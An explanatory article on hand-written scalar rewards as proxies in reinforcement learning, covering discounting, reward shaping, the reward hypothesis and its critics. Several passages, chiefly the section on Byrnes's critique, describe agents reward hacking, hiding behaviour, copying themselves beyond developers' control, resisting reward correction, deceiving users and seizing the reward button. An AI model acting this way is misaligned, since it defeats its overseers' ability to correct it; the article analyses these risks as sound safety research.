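# Scalar rewards written in advance as a proxy for good outcomes in reinforcement learning

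## What a reward function is and why it is written in advance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, produced after each action by a rule called the reward function. The learning algorithm changes the agent so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play Go, drive simulated racing cars and run the cooling of data centres, and AI companies now use it to train language models on mathematics, programming and office work. In almost all these cases, a person decided what would be rewarded before training began. Training then pushes the agent towards whatever the rule rewards, whether or not the designer meant it to.

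### The loop of state, action and reward

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), sets out the usual model. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. One step later, the environment, meaning everything the agent cannot change at will, supplies a new state and a reward. In chess, the state is the position and the action is a legal move. In the textbook's example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical, the state is a list of sensor readings, the action is a target temperature and stirring rate, and the reward is the rate at which the chemical is produced. The reward is always a single number, or scalar, however complicated the designer makes the states and actions.

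The formal name for this set-up is a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions and the probability p(s′, r | s, a) of each next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything in the past that still matters. The same restriction applies to a Markov reward. Suppose a cleaning robot should earn +1 for mopping a floor, but only if it swept that floor first. A Markov reward can express this only when the state records which floors the robot has swept.

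A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: in every state it gives each action a probability. Learning means changing the policy, and the target of the changes is the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run. Usually this is a discounted sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward that follows the next action, R₂ is the one after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives on the hundredth step gets about 37% of its full weight; with γ at 0.9, it gets about 0.003%. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. In a task that never ends, a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, but a discounted sum of bounded rewards stays finite as long as γ is below 1. For example, a steady +1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Because chance affects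 what happens, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over the possible runs.

### A grid world in numbers

In a three-by-three grid, an agent starts in one corner and the goal is the opposite corner. Each action moves the agent one square up, down, left or right, and the run ends at the goal. The shortest route takes four moves. A route that steps forward, steps back to the start and then goes straight to the goal takes six. In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox uses a grid task to contrast a reward of −1 per move with a reward of +1 for each move towards the goal. The table gives the returns for both routes on the three-by-three grid under each of these rules and under a plain bonus on arrival.

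| Reward function | Four moves, γ = 1 | Six moves, γ = 1 | Four moves, γ = 0.9 | Six moves, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every move | −4 | −6 | −3.44 | −4.69 |
| +1 on reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| +1 for a move towards the goal, otherwise 0 | 4 | 5 | 3.44 | 3.79 |

With a reward of −1 per move, the return is minus the number of moves, so an agent maximises it by arriving as soon as possible. A bonus given only on arrival yields the same return for fast and slow routes unless future rewards are discounted. Sutton and Barto set this as an exercise in which a robot earns +1 for escaping a maze, with no discount, and shows no improvement however long it trains. A discount factor of 0.9 makes a faster escape worth more, so the discount factor is part of how the designer specifies the goal.

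The reward in the bottom row ranks the clumsy route above the direct one, even though rewarding every move in the right direction sounds sensible. An agent that moves back and forth forever between the start and the next square never reaches the goal, but its return at γ = 0.9 is 5.26, compared with 3.44 for going straight there. Without discounting, its return has no upper limit.

A square's value also differs from its reward. In the textbook's five-by-five grid, any move out of square A gives a reward of 10 and puts the agent at the bottom edge, where bumping into the wall gives a reward of −1. For an agent that moves at random with γ = 0.9, the expected return from the landing square is −1.3, so A's value is 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8. Another square gives a reward of only 5 but leads to a safer square, so its value is 5.3. Most of the work in a reinforcement learning algorithm is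 estimating values like these.

### The true objective and the proxy

For the small grid, the rule can match what the designer wants exactly, but in most tasks it doesn't. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it, and the proxy reward is what training uses in its place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is not clear which function of camera images and joint positions would measure whether the table is clean. A designer can write a simple function that roughly captures the goal, but the robot may then maximise that function without doing the job.

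A proxy that differs from the objective can still be the best reward for achieving it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues draw the same distinction with a comparison from biology. A fitness function scores an agent's entire lifetime, much as reproductive success scores an animal's, while the reward function supplies the signals the agent learns from along the way. The designer then searches for the reward function that leads to the highest expected fitness, and that function may look quite unlike fitness itself. For example, monkeys will work for hours at mechanical puzzles without being given food. Singh and colleagues take such curiosity to be a built-in reward, which evolution probably favoured because exploring helped animals survive and reproduce.

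Even in video games, which keep score, an agent's training reward can differ from the score, and the score can differ from the point of the game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reviews how researchers use a popular collection of Atari games and shows both gaps. Researchers judge an agent by its undiscounted score, but most agents train on the discounted sum because this gives better scores in practice. Many agents also train on rescaled points. DQN, the first program to reach human-level play in a large fraction of the games, replaced every reward with −1, 0 or +1 according to its sign, so that a single configuration of the algorithm could handle games with very different point scales. A ten-point target and a thousand-point target therefore gave the same reward in training. In some games, an agent can maximise its score by collecting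 small rewards in a loop while ignoring what a human player would call the point of the game, as a well-known boat-racing agent did.

### One number, two jobs

Sparse rewards come rarely, often only on success. In chess, for example, an agent might receive +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for everything in between. Dense rewards come at most steps, as when a walking robot is rewarded in proportion to its forward motion. The difference matters because a reward both defines the task and provides the "bread crumbs" that let the agent learn to solve it efficiently. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) credits the distinction between these two roles to Jonathan Sorg.

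Abel and colleagues picture a designer, Alice, who writes a reward function to get a learning agent, Bob, to pursue a task she has in mind. Whether the reward captures her task correctly depends on how it ranks Bob's possible ways of behaving, not on how he learns. Bob may fail to learn even from a correct reward. A reward of +1 for proving a hard theorem and 0 otherwise may capture the task well enough, but an agent that never finds a proof receives only zeros and learns nothing from them.

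Sutton and Barto write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." A chess program should earn reward for winning and not for taking pieces or holding the centre, because otherwise it might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. A designer who knows something useful about how to play should put that knowledge in the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of how good each position is. Knox gives nearly the same rule, that the reward should measure outcomes and leave out how to reach them.

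Designers often break this rule because rewarding only the final outcome can make training slow. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) reviews the reward functions behind several well-known successes. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, trained on a weighted sum of many signals from the game, with weights that expert players chose at the start of the project. When its developers rewarded only winning and losing, training was an order of magnitude slower and partly stalled midway. Sony's racing agent for Gran Turismo earned reward for progress around the track, with penalties for hitting walls and leaving the course. Behind a fast opponent, the agent learned to follow and collect reward without risking a collision, until the developers added a reward for overtaking.

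Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. These extra rewards go into the same sum as the real ones, so a hint about method can become part of the task, as it did in the bottom row of the table. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found shaping in 13, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. They could characterise eight of those 13 in full, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward. Most designers also adjust their rewards by trial and error, according to a survey by the same group.

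The distinction between what an agent should achieve and how it should achieve it is not always clear, even in Sutton and Barto's own example of a robot arm. The arm gets +1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty for jerky movement. The owner may want smooth movement for its own sake, or the penalty may be a hint about good technique, and it is impossible to tell which from the reward alone.

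### Why the rule comes first

The mathematics of reinforcement learning does not require anyone to fix the reward before training. Singh and colleagues point out that reward is an abstract signal whose source does not matter to the theory or the algorithms. A person could, for example, type in a number after every action.

The main obstacle to having people score an agent's behaviour during training is the number of judgements required. Christiano and colleagues call direct human feedback "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, and agents commonly choose an action every fourth frame, so a thousand hours of play contain 54 million decisions. Contractors in their experiments took three to five seconds to compare two short clips of behaviour. At four seconds a judgement, one person would need roughly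 60,000 hours, or about thirty years of full-time work, to score every decision in a single training run of that length.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the need for a person to judge every step by asking people for several hundred to several thousand comparisons, fitting a function to the answers, and using that function, called a reward model, to supply the rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which took them between 30 minutes and five hours. The reward is no longer written in advance, since the model keeps changing as answers come in, but a formula still replaces human judgment at nearly every step.

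A fixed rule also costs little to run and gives the same answer each time. This matters for language models, which are commonly trained by having the model attempt one task many times and reinforcing whatever the better attempts did. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They report that each task pairs a written instruction with a grader, typically a set of software tests or a second language model that marks the answer against a rubric. A model's marks are less repeatable than a test's, but the rubric is still written in advance. The interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, compared with an estimated $2,400 of computing to train on it. The buyer therefore pays for the human judgement once, at the start, and reuses it for every attempt.

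Sparse reward causes the same difficulty here as in games. If every attempt at a task fails, there is no success to compare with the failures, and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore look for tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 tries.

Researchers also write rewards in advance so that they can compare results. Mathewson notes that when the reward belongs to the environment rather than the agent, everyone's agents face the same standard. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), a widely used library of training environments, gave every environment a strict version number because any change would make results from before and after "incomparable." For the same reason, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, never edits a published release. Each correction produces a new release with its own record of tasks, code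 and websites, and *OSWorld 2.0* advises comparing scores only within a release. Revising a reward partway through an experiment might improve it, but results from before and after the change would no longer be comparable.

Sometimes a task already has a score that can serve as the reward. Machado and colleagues value Atari games partly because an independent party developed them, which leaves them "free of experimenter's bias." A researcher who uses the game's score cannot have designed it to favour a particular algorithm. Even ready-made scores can need work, however. The reward for Go was simple, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but Mathewson points out that human players do not always agree on when a game is over and who has won. The programmers had to adopt a particular set of rules under which a computer can score any final position.

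### Rewards outside the laboratory

All these reasons hold best in worlds that people have built. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that "we do not program the world." Whoever wrote a simulated task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, also decided what counted as doing well and coded it. A kitchen or a hospital ward has no built-in reward function. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if somebody has to write a new reward for every setting.

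Mathewson therefore separates two problems. The "RL Problem" is how to maximise a given reward efficiently, and the "Reward Problem" is where the reward comes from, who designs it and how. Researchers have worked hard on maximising rewards and, in Mathewson's view, far too little on obtaining them. Mathewson argues that rewards have always come from humans and will for the foreseeable future. Atari scores fit this claim only loosely, because their designers had human players in mind, but Mathewson's practical proposal doesn't depend on it. Mathewson wants researchers to ask people many more kinds of question, such as which end states they want or how they would rank several attempts, and to build reward models from the answers. The paper relies on case studies and includes no experiment to show that this would work. Mathewson also concedes that people disagree with one another, and with themselves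 from one day to the next, which is a serious difficulty for the proposal.

AI companies have since partly got around this by programming small pieces of the world. The firms that Barber and Denain describe build working copies of Airbnb, Excel or a financial data terminal, and attach graders to tasks inside them. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Inside the Airbnb copy, a program can check whether the agent found the cheapest two-bedroom listing, but the check may not cover everything a customer wants. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions to a programming task may pass the tests while only some of them are well engineered. Interviewees consistently said that the most important quality in a task is resistance to reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways that fail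 the true objective. One founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to achieve this.

Researchers have given four main answers to when this number is a good enough stand-in for a good outcome. The most confident hold that a single reward signal is enough, in line with what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. Others hold that a good outcome has several parts, such as speed and safety, and that the agent needs a separate number for each. A third group treats the written reward as only evidence of what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in light of the setting the designer had in mind and not follow to the letter. A fourth group doubts that the reward is the agent's goal at all. They argue that reward shapes behaviour during training, and that the trained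 agent may pursue something else.

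## The case that a single reward signal is enough

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal, but leaves open how an agent would learn to reach its goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out that if the hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is what the computer scientist John McCarthy called "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world," then solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI.

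*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) goes further than Sutton's earlier reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal has a matching reward. It proposes that the abilities people associate with intelligence can all be explained as ways of earning more reward, and it warns readers not to confuse this with the earlier hypothesis. Under the newer proposal, pursuing almost any single reward in a complex enough environment would lead an agent to develop perception, memory, language, planning and the other abilities of intelligence.

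### A simple goal in a complicated world

The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel rewarded only for reducing its hunger. To keep hunger down all year, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember where they are. It also has to mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. Nobody needs to reward these abilities separately, because a squirrel without them goes hungry. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness needs to recognise dirty dishes and grip them, and may do better if it can persuade small children to make less mess.

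Silver and colleagues admit that a designer can pick a reward to produce nearly any behaviour, for example by rewarding each grammatical sentence. They hypothesise that abilities arise without a reward chosen for each one. They think the choice of reward hardly matters, and illustrate this with an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. A very good pebble collector would need to understand tides, use vehicles, talk people into helping, invent new machinery and perhaps found a company.

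The best evidence "Reward Is Enough" offers is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics, the shape of groups of stones and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero received a reward only for the final result of each game. It learned all these skills together and found openings that were new to human players. The same method produced different skills in chess.

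AlphaZero shows that one sparse reward can be enough in a board game, where winning is exactly what the designers wanted and a computer can play millions of games. Silver and colleagues extend this claim to the natural world on grounds of plausibility. In *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), Roitblat complains that their thesis is too vague to mean much and that they repeat it where they should give evidence. Lecture slides from McGill University more kindly describe their paper as a "thought experiment." Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they concede that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

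Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't show that a reward produces good outcomes. If rewards based on hunger, cleanliness and pebbles would all lead to much the same abilities, then an agent's abilities are no evidence that its designer chose the right reward. The case that a single reward is enough for good outcomes depends instead on the older hypothesis that a single number can represent what people want.

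### What one number can carry

Silver and colleagues state that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and a preference for or against risk. They make this claim in one sentence without worked examples, but simple arithmetic shows what they mean.

Bowling and colleagues suggest the example of a driverless taxi that runs between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its designer might weight these goals by subtracting 1 point for each minute of the journey, half a point for each kilowatt-hour, and 1,000 points for a collision. The weights act as exchange rates between the goals. A short cut that saves two minutes but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision gains 2 points and loses 1 on average, so the taxi should take it. A designer who finds that appalling has to raise the penalty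 for a collision above 2,000. Deciding how many minutes a collision is worth is still difficult, but the designer can't write the reward without doing it.

The discount factor, γ, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. An agent that can have 10 points now or 15 after a five-step delay should take the 10 if γ is 0.9, but wait if γ is 0.95.

Attitudes to risk are harder to express in a single reward. An agent that maximises expected points will prefer an even chance of 0 or 100 to a certain 49, since the gamble averages 50. To make the agent cautious, the designer can withhold reward until the end of the run and then give it the square root of its total points. The certain 49 now yields a reward of 7, while the gamble yields 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 5. But this reward depends on all the points the agent has earned, so the state has to include a running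 total to keep the reward Markov.

Silver and colleagues also count human responses as possible rewards, such as a thumbs-up, a later questionnaire or a spoken remark. A person can therefore supply a number for a goal they can't define but would recognise on sight.

### Five conditions on a goal

These examples show that some goals can be expressed as a single number. Bowling and colleagues tried to find exactly which ones can. They wanted to list every assumption the hypothesis depends on, not to defend it, although two of them work at Google DeepMind and the other two at the University of Alberta, where Sutton also teaches.

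The argument starts with a mathematical definition of a goal. A history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did, in order. A goal is a ranking of histories. Because chance affects which history occurs, the ranking also has to cover gambles, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. The ranking does not depend on the environment, which only limits which histories can occur. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point in time onwards, the gamble it produces never ranks below the other's.

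Four of the five conditions in Bowling and colleagues' paper come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to describe rational choice under uncertainty.

Completeness requires that for any two options, such as an apple and a banana, a person either prefers one or likes them equally. Transitivity rules out cycles by requiring that if the apple is at least as good as the banana, and the banana is at least as good as the chocolate, then the apple is at least as good as the chocolate.

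Independence requires that a preference between two outcomes stay the same when each is mixed with the same third outcome at the same odds. Suppose one coin gives an apple on heads, a second, equally weighted coin gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however the coins are weighted. Continuity requires that if someone ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, some weighting of the first coin makes them indifferent between flipping it and getting a banana.

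Break-even points turn a ranking into numbers. If the apple scores 1, the chocolate scores 0, and the person is indifferent between a banana and a gamble that gives the apple 70% of the time and the chocolate otherwise, then the banana scores 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking meets all four conditions exactly when every outcome can be given a score, called a utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

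These four conditions are enough to define a kind of reward. After each step, the designer could give the agent a reward equal to the change in the utility of the history so far, and these rewards would add up to the utility of the whole run. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened since the beginning, and the agent and the designer may both lack the memory to compute it. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference.

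Take two possible histories, A and B, and put the same single step t in front of both. Write u for utility and t·A for "step t, then A." The fifth condition is that the extra step may shrink the difference between A and B by some factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, but may not change it in any other way:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

If A is better than B by 10 and γ(t) is 0.9, then t·A must be better than t·B by 9. The factor depends on the step but must be the same for every A and B. When γ(t) is 1, the condition means that a person who faces a coin toss between two histories doesn't mind which of them the extra step delays, even if one is much better than the other.

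The reward follows in two lines. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. Then t·B is just the step t on its own. Give the utility of that one step the name r(t), and the condition becomes:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here h is any history. The value of a run is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Applying the formula repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on, which is the return that reinforcement learning maximises, except that the discount can vary from step to step. If γ(t) is always 1, the return is a plain sum of rewards. If γ(t) is 0 at some step, later rewards don't count, as when a game ends. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking meets the five conditions if and only if a reward and a discount of this form reproduce it. The preferences determine the discount, and the reward up to a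 choice of units.

No Markov reward fits a cleaning robot that should earn credit for mopping only after it has swept. If the robot hasn't swept, mopping is no better than standing idle, so the difference in utility between the two histories is 0. If a sweeping step is added before both histories, mopping is better, and no value of γ(t) turns a difference of 0 into a positive one. The remedy, as before, is to let the state record which floors the robot has swept, so that mopping a swept floor and mopping an unswept one count as different steps.

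Bowling and colleagues apply the same remedy to a case about risk. An agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its designer scores each plan by its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which scores better if the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance. The agent can follow this second plan only if its state includes the first reward.

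Goals with a hard limit, such as being as fast as possible while keeping average energy use under a cap, can violate the axioms of independence and continuity. This is one of the main arguments for using several separate reward numbers instead of one.

### A reward that exists and a reward someone can write

Given the theorem, anyone who thinks that no scalar reward can express a certain goal has to say which condition the goal breaks, or which part of the set-up misdescribes it. A defender of the hypothesis has to maintain that real goals meet all five conditions, which Bowling and colleagues do not argue. They mention Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments in which people choose inconsistently, and reply that a goal is different from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That is a fair reply if people have consistent goals but pursue them badly, though it helps less if their goals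 are incomplete, for instance if someone has no settled view on how to trade mercy against justice.

The theorem also proves only that a suitable reward exists. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing it, but the algorithm starts from the designer's preferences, which the designer has trouble stating. The formula also needs a reward and a discount for every possible step, and a step includes whatever the agent observes. A black-and-white image of only ten by ten pixels can take about 10³⁰ forms. For the table-cleaning robot, the theorem guarantees that a designer with complete and consistent preferences has a matching reward function, but the programmers still don't know which function it is. Because the theorem covers only exact matches, they also can't use it to estimate how much they lose by getting the function slightly wrong.

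Another limit is that, when the goal belongs to a designer rather than the agent, the theorem covers preferences about the world only as far as the designer's observations reveal it. Bowling and colleagues extend their result to this case by ranking histories of what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes. Two runs that look identical to the designer must therefore receive the same rank. If a taxi scrapes a parked car and the designer never finds out, the scrape can't count against the taxi.

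### Grounded rewards

In practice, the single-signal view needs an account of where the reward comes from. Four years after *Reward is enough*, Silver and Sutton (2025) gave theirs in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*. They argue that AI has relied too heavily on what people already know, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

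Silver and Sutton object that developers reward language models according to "human prejudgement." For example, an expert marks a model's health advice as good or bad before anyone has followed it, so the mark measures what the expert expects to happen. If a better treatment looks wrong to the expert, the agent gets no credit for finding it, so the expert's understanding limits what the agent can learn. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on expert answers a thousand years ago might have learned to explain a physical problem in religious terms, and one trained three hundred years ago in Newton's terms. People got beyond each of these ways of thinking by making predictions and checking them against the world.

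A grounded reward measures the consequences of an action. For a health assistant, it might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels, and for a science agent trying to slow global warming, it might be based on measured carbon dioxide levels. Silver and Sutton list many more candidates, including profit, crop yields, error rates, exam results and "likes." Human opinion can also count if it comes after the event. For example, someone's report that a cake was good is a grounded reward if they have eaten it, but an expert's approval of the recipe is a prejudgement.

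Grounding the reward in measurements removes the error from an expert's mistaken forecast, but what the instrument measures can still differ from what the person wants. For example, resting heart rate usually falls as people get fitter, but it also falls when they take beta blockers. People already chase exam results at the expense of learning, and likes at the expense of good writing. Someone also still has to choose which measurements count, and how much, before the agent can learn from them.

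Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents trained by trial and error mastered backgammon, Go, poker and *StarCraft II* but did not move from problems with "singular, precisely defined rewards" to real ones with many "seemingly ill-defined rewards." Language models trained on human text did become general, and most of the field turned to them. According to the chapter, this shift gained generality but lost an agent's ability to discover things for itself. Silver and Sutton hope to recover that ability now that agents can operate computers and laboratory equipment. They also concede that pursuing one fixed signal does not look like a way to build an assistant that does whatever its user asks.

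### Letting the user adjust the reward

Their solution has two levels. At the lower level, an agent maximises a scalar reward as usual. A neural network computes that reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, so it can select and combine measurements to suit the user's request. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user asks for help with Spanish, it might be their Spanish exam results. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and these reports are used to adjust the network.

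In an invented example, the fitness reward starts as one point per thousand steps plus one point per hour of sleep. A day of 20,000 steps and five hours' sleep scores 25, against 16 for a day of 8,000 steps and eight hours' sleep, so the agent learns to push the user towards long walks late at night. When the user reports being exhausted, the upper level raises the weight on sleep from 1 to 5. The scores become 45 and 48, and the agent changes its advice. A few complaints have redirected a system that learns from thousands of measurements, which is why Silver and Sutton say that a little human data could support much independent learning.

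The reward is still a single number, but the designer no longer writes it in advance. Instead, the designer writes the list of possible measurements and the rule for learning from complaints. This resembles the reward model of Christiano and colleagues, which also changed as people's answers came in. Their model predicted which clip of behaviour a person would prefer, however, while this one combines measured results. The arrangement is even closer to the distinction Singh and colleagues drew between a fitness function used to judge an agent and a reward used to guide its learning. Silver and Sutton note that one could treat the user's satisfaction as the agent's real objective and the weighted measurements as a means to it.

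Silver and Sutton count this flexibility as a safety advantage because a designer who has chosen a bad reward can often correct it gradually. In one thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips converts the whole Earth into them. They reply that signs of human concern could change the reward long before that. People similarly revise the targets they set for one another when they notice someone gaming them. Silver and Sutton add that, as with human targets, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment," and that people have fewer opportunities to step in when agents act alone for long periods. The chapter sketches this scheme in a few paragraphs, without an algorithm or experiment.

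### Whether correction keeps working

Byrnes (2025), who works full-time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, accepts much of this argument in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes also expects powerful AI to come from such agents, and agrees that developers can fix bad rewards by trial and error today. They train an agent, watch what it does and, if they dislike the result, switch it off, change the reward and try again. For the boat-racing agent that collected points in a loop, they might add waypoints along the course.

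The disagreement is about what happens when agents become good at planning in the real world. A competent planner prepares for likely obstacles, just as a person who suspects the cafeteria is closed packs a lunch. If developers tend to change the reward when they see certain behaviour, that tendency is another obstacle to plan around. The agent might hide the behaviour, or copy itself to a computer the developers don't control. Byrnes therefore predicts a long run of successes and profits followed by a sudden failure. Early warning signs might not help, since developers would train away the visible misbehaviour and believe they had solved the problem.

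The definition of the return shows why an agent would have an incentive to prevent correction. Suppose an agent has found a shortcut worth 10 points a step, and that after ten steps its designers will notice and change the reward so that the shortcut earns only 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the agent's return is about 276 if it accepts the correction and 1,000 if it can prevent it, so prevention is worthwhile even if it means losing 700 points. With γ at 0.9, the two returns are about 72 and 100, so prevention is worth at most 28 points. Shorter horizons weaken the incentive, but Byrnes points out that they also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. The calculation assumes that the agent actually aims to maximize its return, which other researchers dispute.

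The two-level scheme doesn't obviously avoid this problem. Byrnes imagines the upper level choosing among rewards built from a hundred measurements, and argues that every one of these rewards would be dangerous if a powerful agent maximised it. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it depends on a Spanish exam in five years, the agent can bribe the examiner. Improving how the upper level chooses doesn't help if every available reward is dangerous. Making the user's satisfaction the real objective removes the agent's reason to resist adjustments to the weights, but gives it a reason to pressure or deceive the user into giving favourable reports.

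In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver replied that if the overall goal is human well-being and the system understands signs of distress, it would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research. His reply works for an agent that reads distress as information about what people want, but not for one that aims to keep the count of distress signals low, which is what a scalar reward computed from those signals trains an agent to do.

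A commenter on Byrnes's post offers a stronger reply, suggesting that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build very capable agents. An AI researcher trained on rewards it can cheat would produce papers that look good and code that doesn't work, and its abilities would stop improving. The company would need a lasting fix to make money, and that fix would also help keep the agent safe. AlphaZero fits this suggestion, since nobody can cheat at Go and the program became far better than human players.

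Byrnes answers that developers can get honest results without any such fix by delaying the reward. They could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars. They would press a reward button only after the money had been in the bank for a while and someone had checked where it came from, so faked success would go unrewarded. This requires an agent that can learn from very sparse rewards, which Byrnes expects any truly general AI to be able to do. The method would work until the agent was able to seize the button.

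The reader who raised the objection replied that an agent that could earn a billion dollars if left alone for a year could probably also seize the button, so it would be a reason for optimism if it didn't. Byrnes agreed that this would be encouraging in an agent that could seize the button and chose not to, but he had been describing one that couldn't yet. They also disagreed about whether people can check an AI's work on safety. The reader thought checking work is usually much easier than doing it. Byrnes noted that experts have disagreed about alignment for years, so an agent rewarded for convincing them could succeed with a wrong answer. Another commenter thought the important question was how capable agents will be when the fixes stop working. If agents can already do useful safety research by then, developers may have time to find something better.

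Neither side has an experiment that settles the question. Both accept that people can correct an agent's reward if the agent can't interfere. Byrnes gives a reason to expect that agents able to interfere would resist, but doesn't estimate when the resistance would begin. He believes that a safe reward function probably exists, although nobody has found one. The replies give reasons to hope that the problem will arise late or be solved along the way, but none of them describes a reward that a strong planner would have no reason to protect or exploit.

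### The attempt to build it

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. That month Silver told WIRED, in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, that human data is "like a kind of fossil fuel," while a system that learns for itself can keep learning without limit. In June the company chose Google Cloud for its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it confirmed the six senior hires, three of whom had worked with Silver on DeepMind's *StarCraft II* program. It declined to comment further, and Kahn reports no trained system or experimental results.

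Sutton has also cofounded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed. Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes its aim as building agents that never stop learning. The founders argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. The same reasoning counts against a reward that someone writes once and never updates.

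The most specific public description of Ineffable's plan comes from an investor. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write that the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. That would be a purer test of the single-signal view than any current language model. Byrnes regards the friendliness of today's chatbots as at least some evidence of good behaviour underneath, because they take most of their habits from human writing. An agent that began with no human text would lack those habits, so its good behaviour would depend more on the reward being right.

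## The case that good outcomes need more than one number

Vamplew, Smith and ten colleagues replied to Silver and colleagues in the same year with *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They agree that maximising reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but they object to reducing the reward to a single number. They point out that Silver and colleagues' own examples involve several objectives. A squirrel might aim to survive, reproduce or avoid pain, and a kitchen robot might aim for healthy meals or its user's approval. These aims can conflict, so a designer who can give only one number must pick one aim or blend them.

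The alternative is a vector reward, which has a separate number for each objective. After a trip, a driverless taxi might receive one number for time, one for energy use and one for collisions. The agent adds up the rewards for each objective separately, so its return is also a vector. A utility function then converts these totals into a measure of how good they are overall. This function might be a weighted sum or something else, such as the lowest total.

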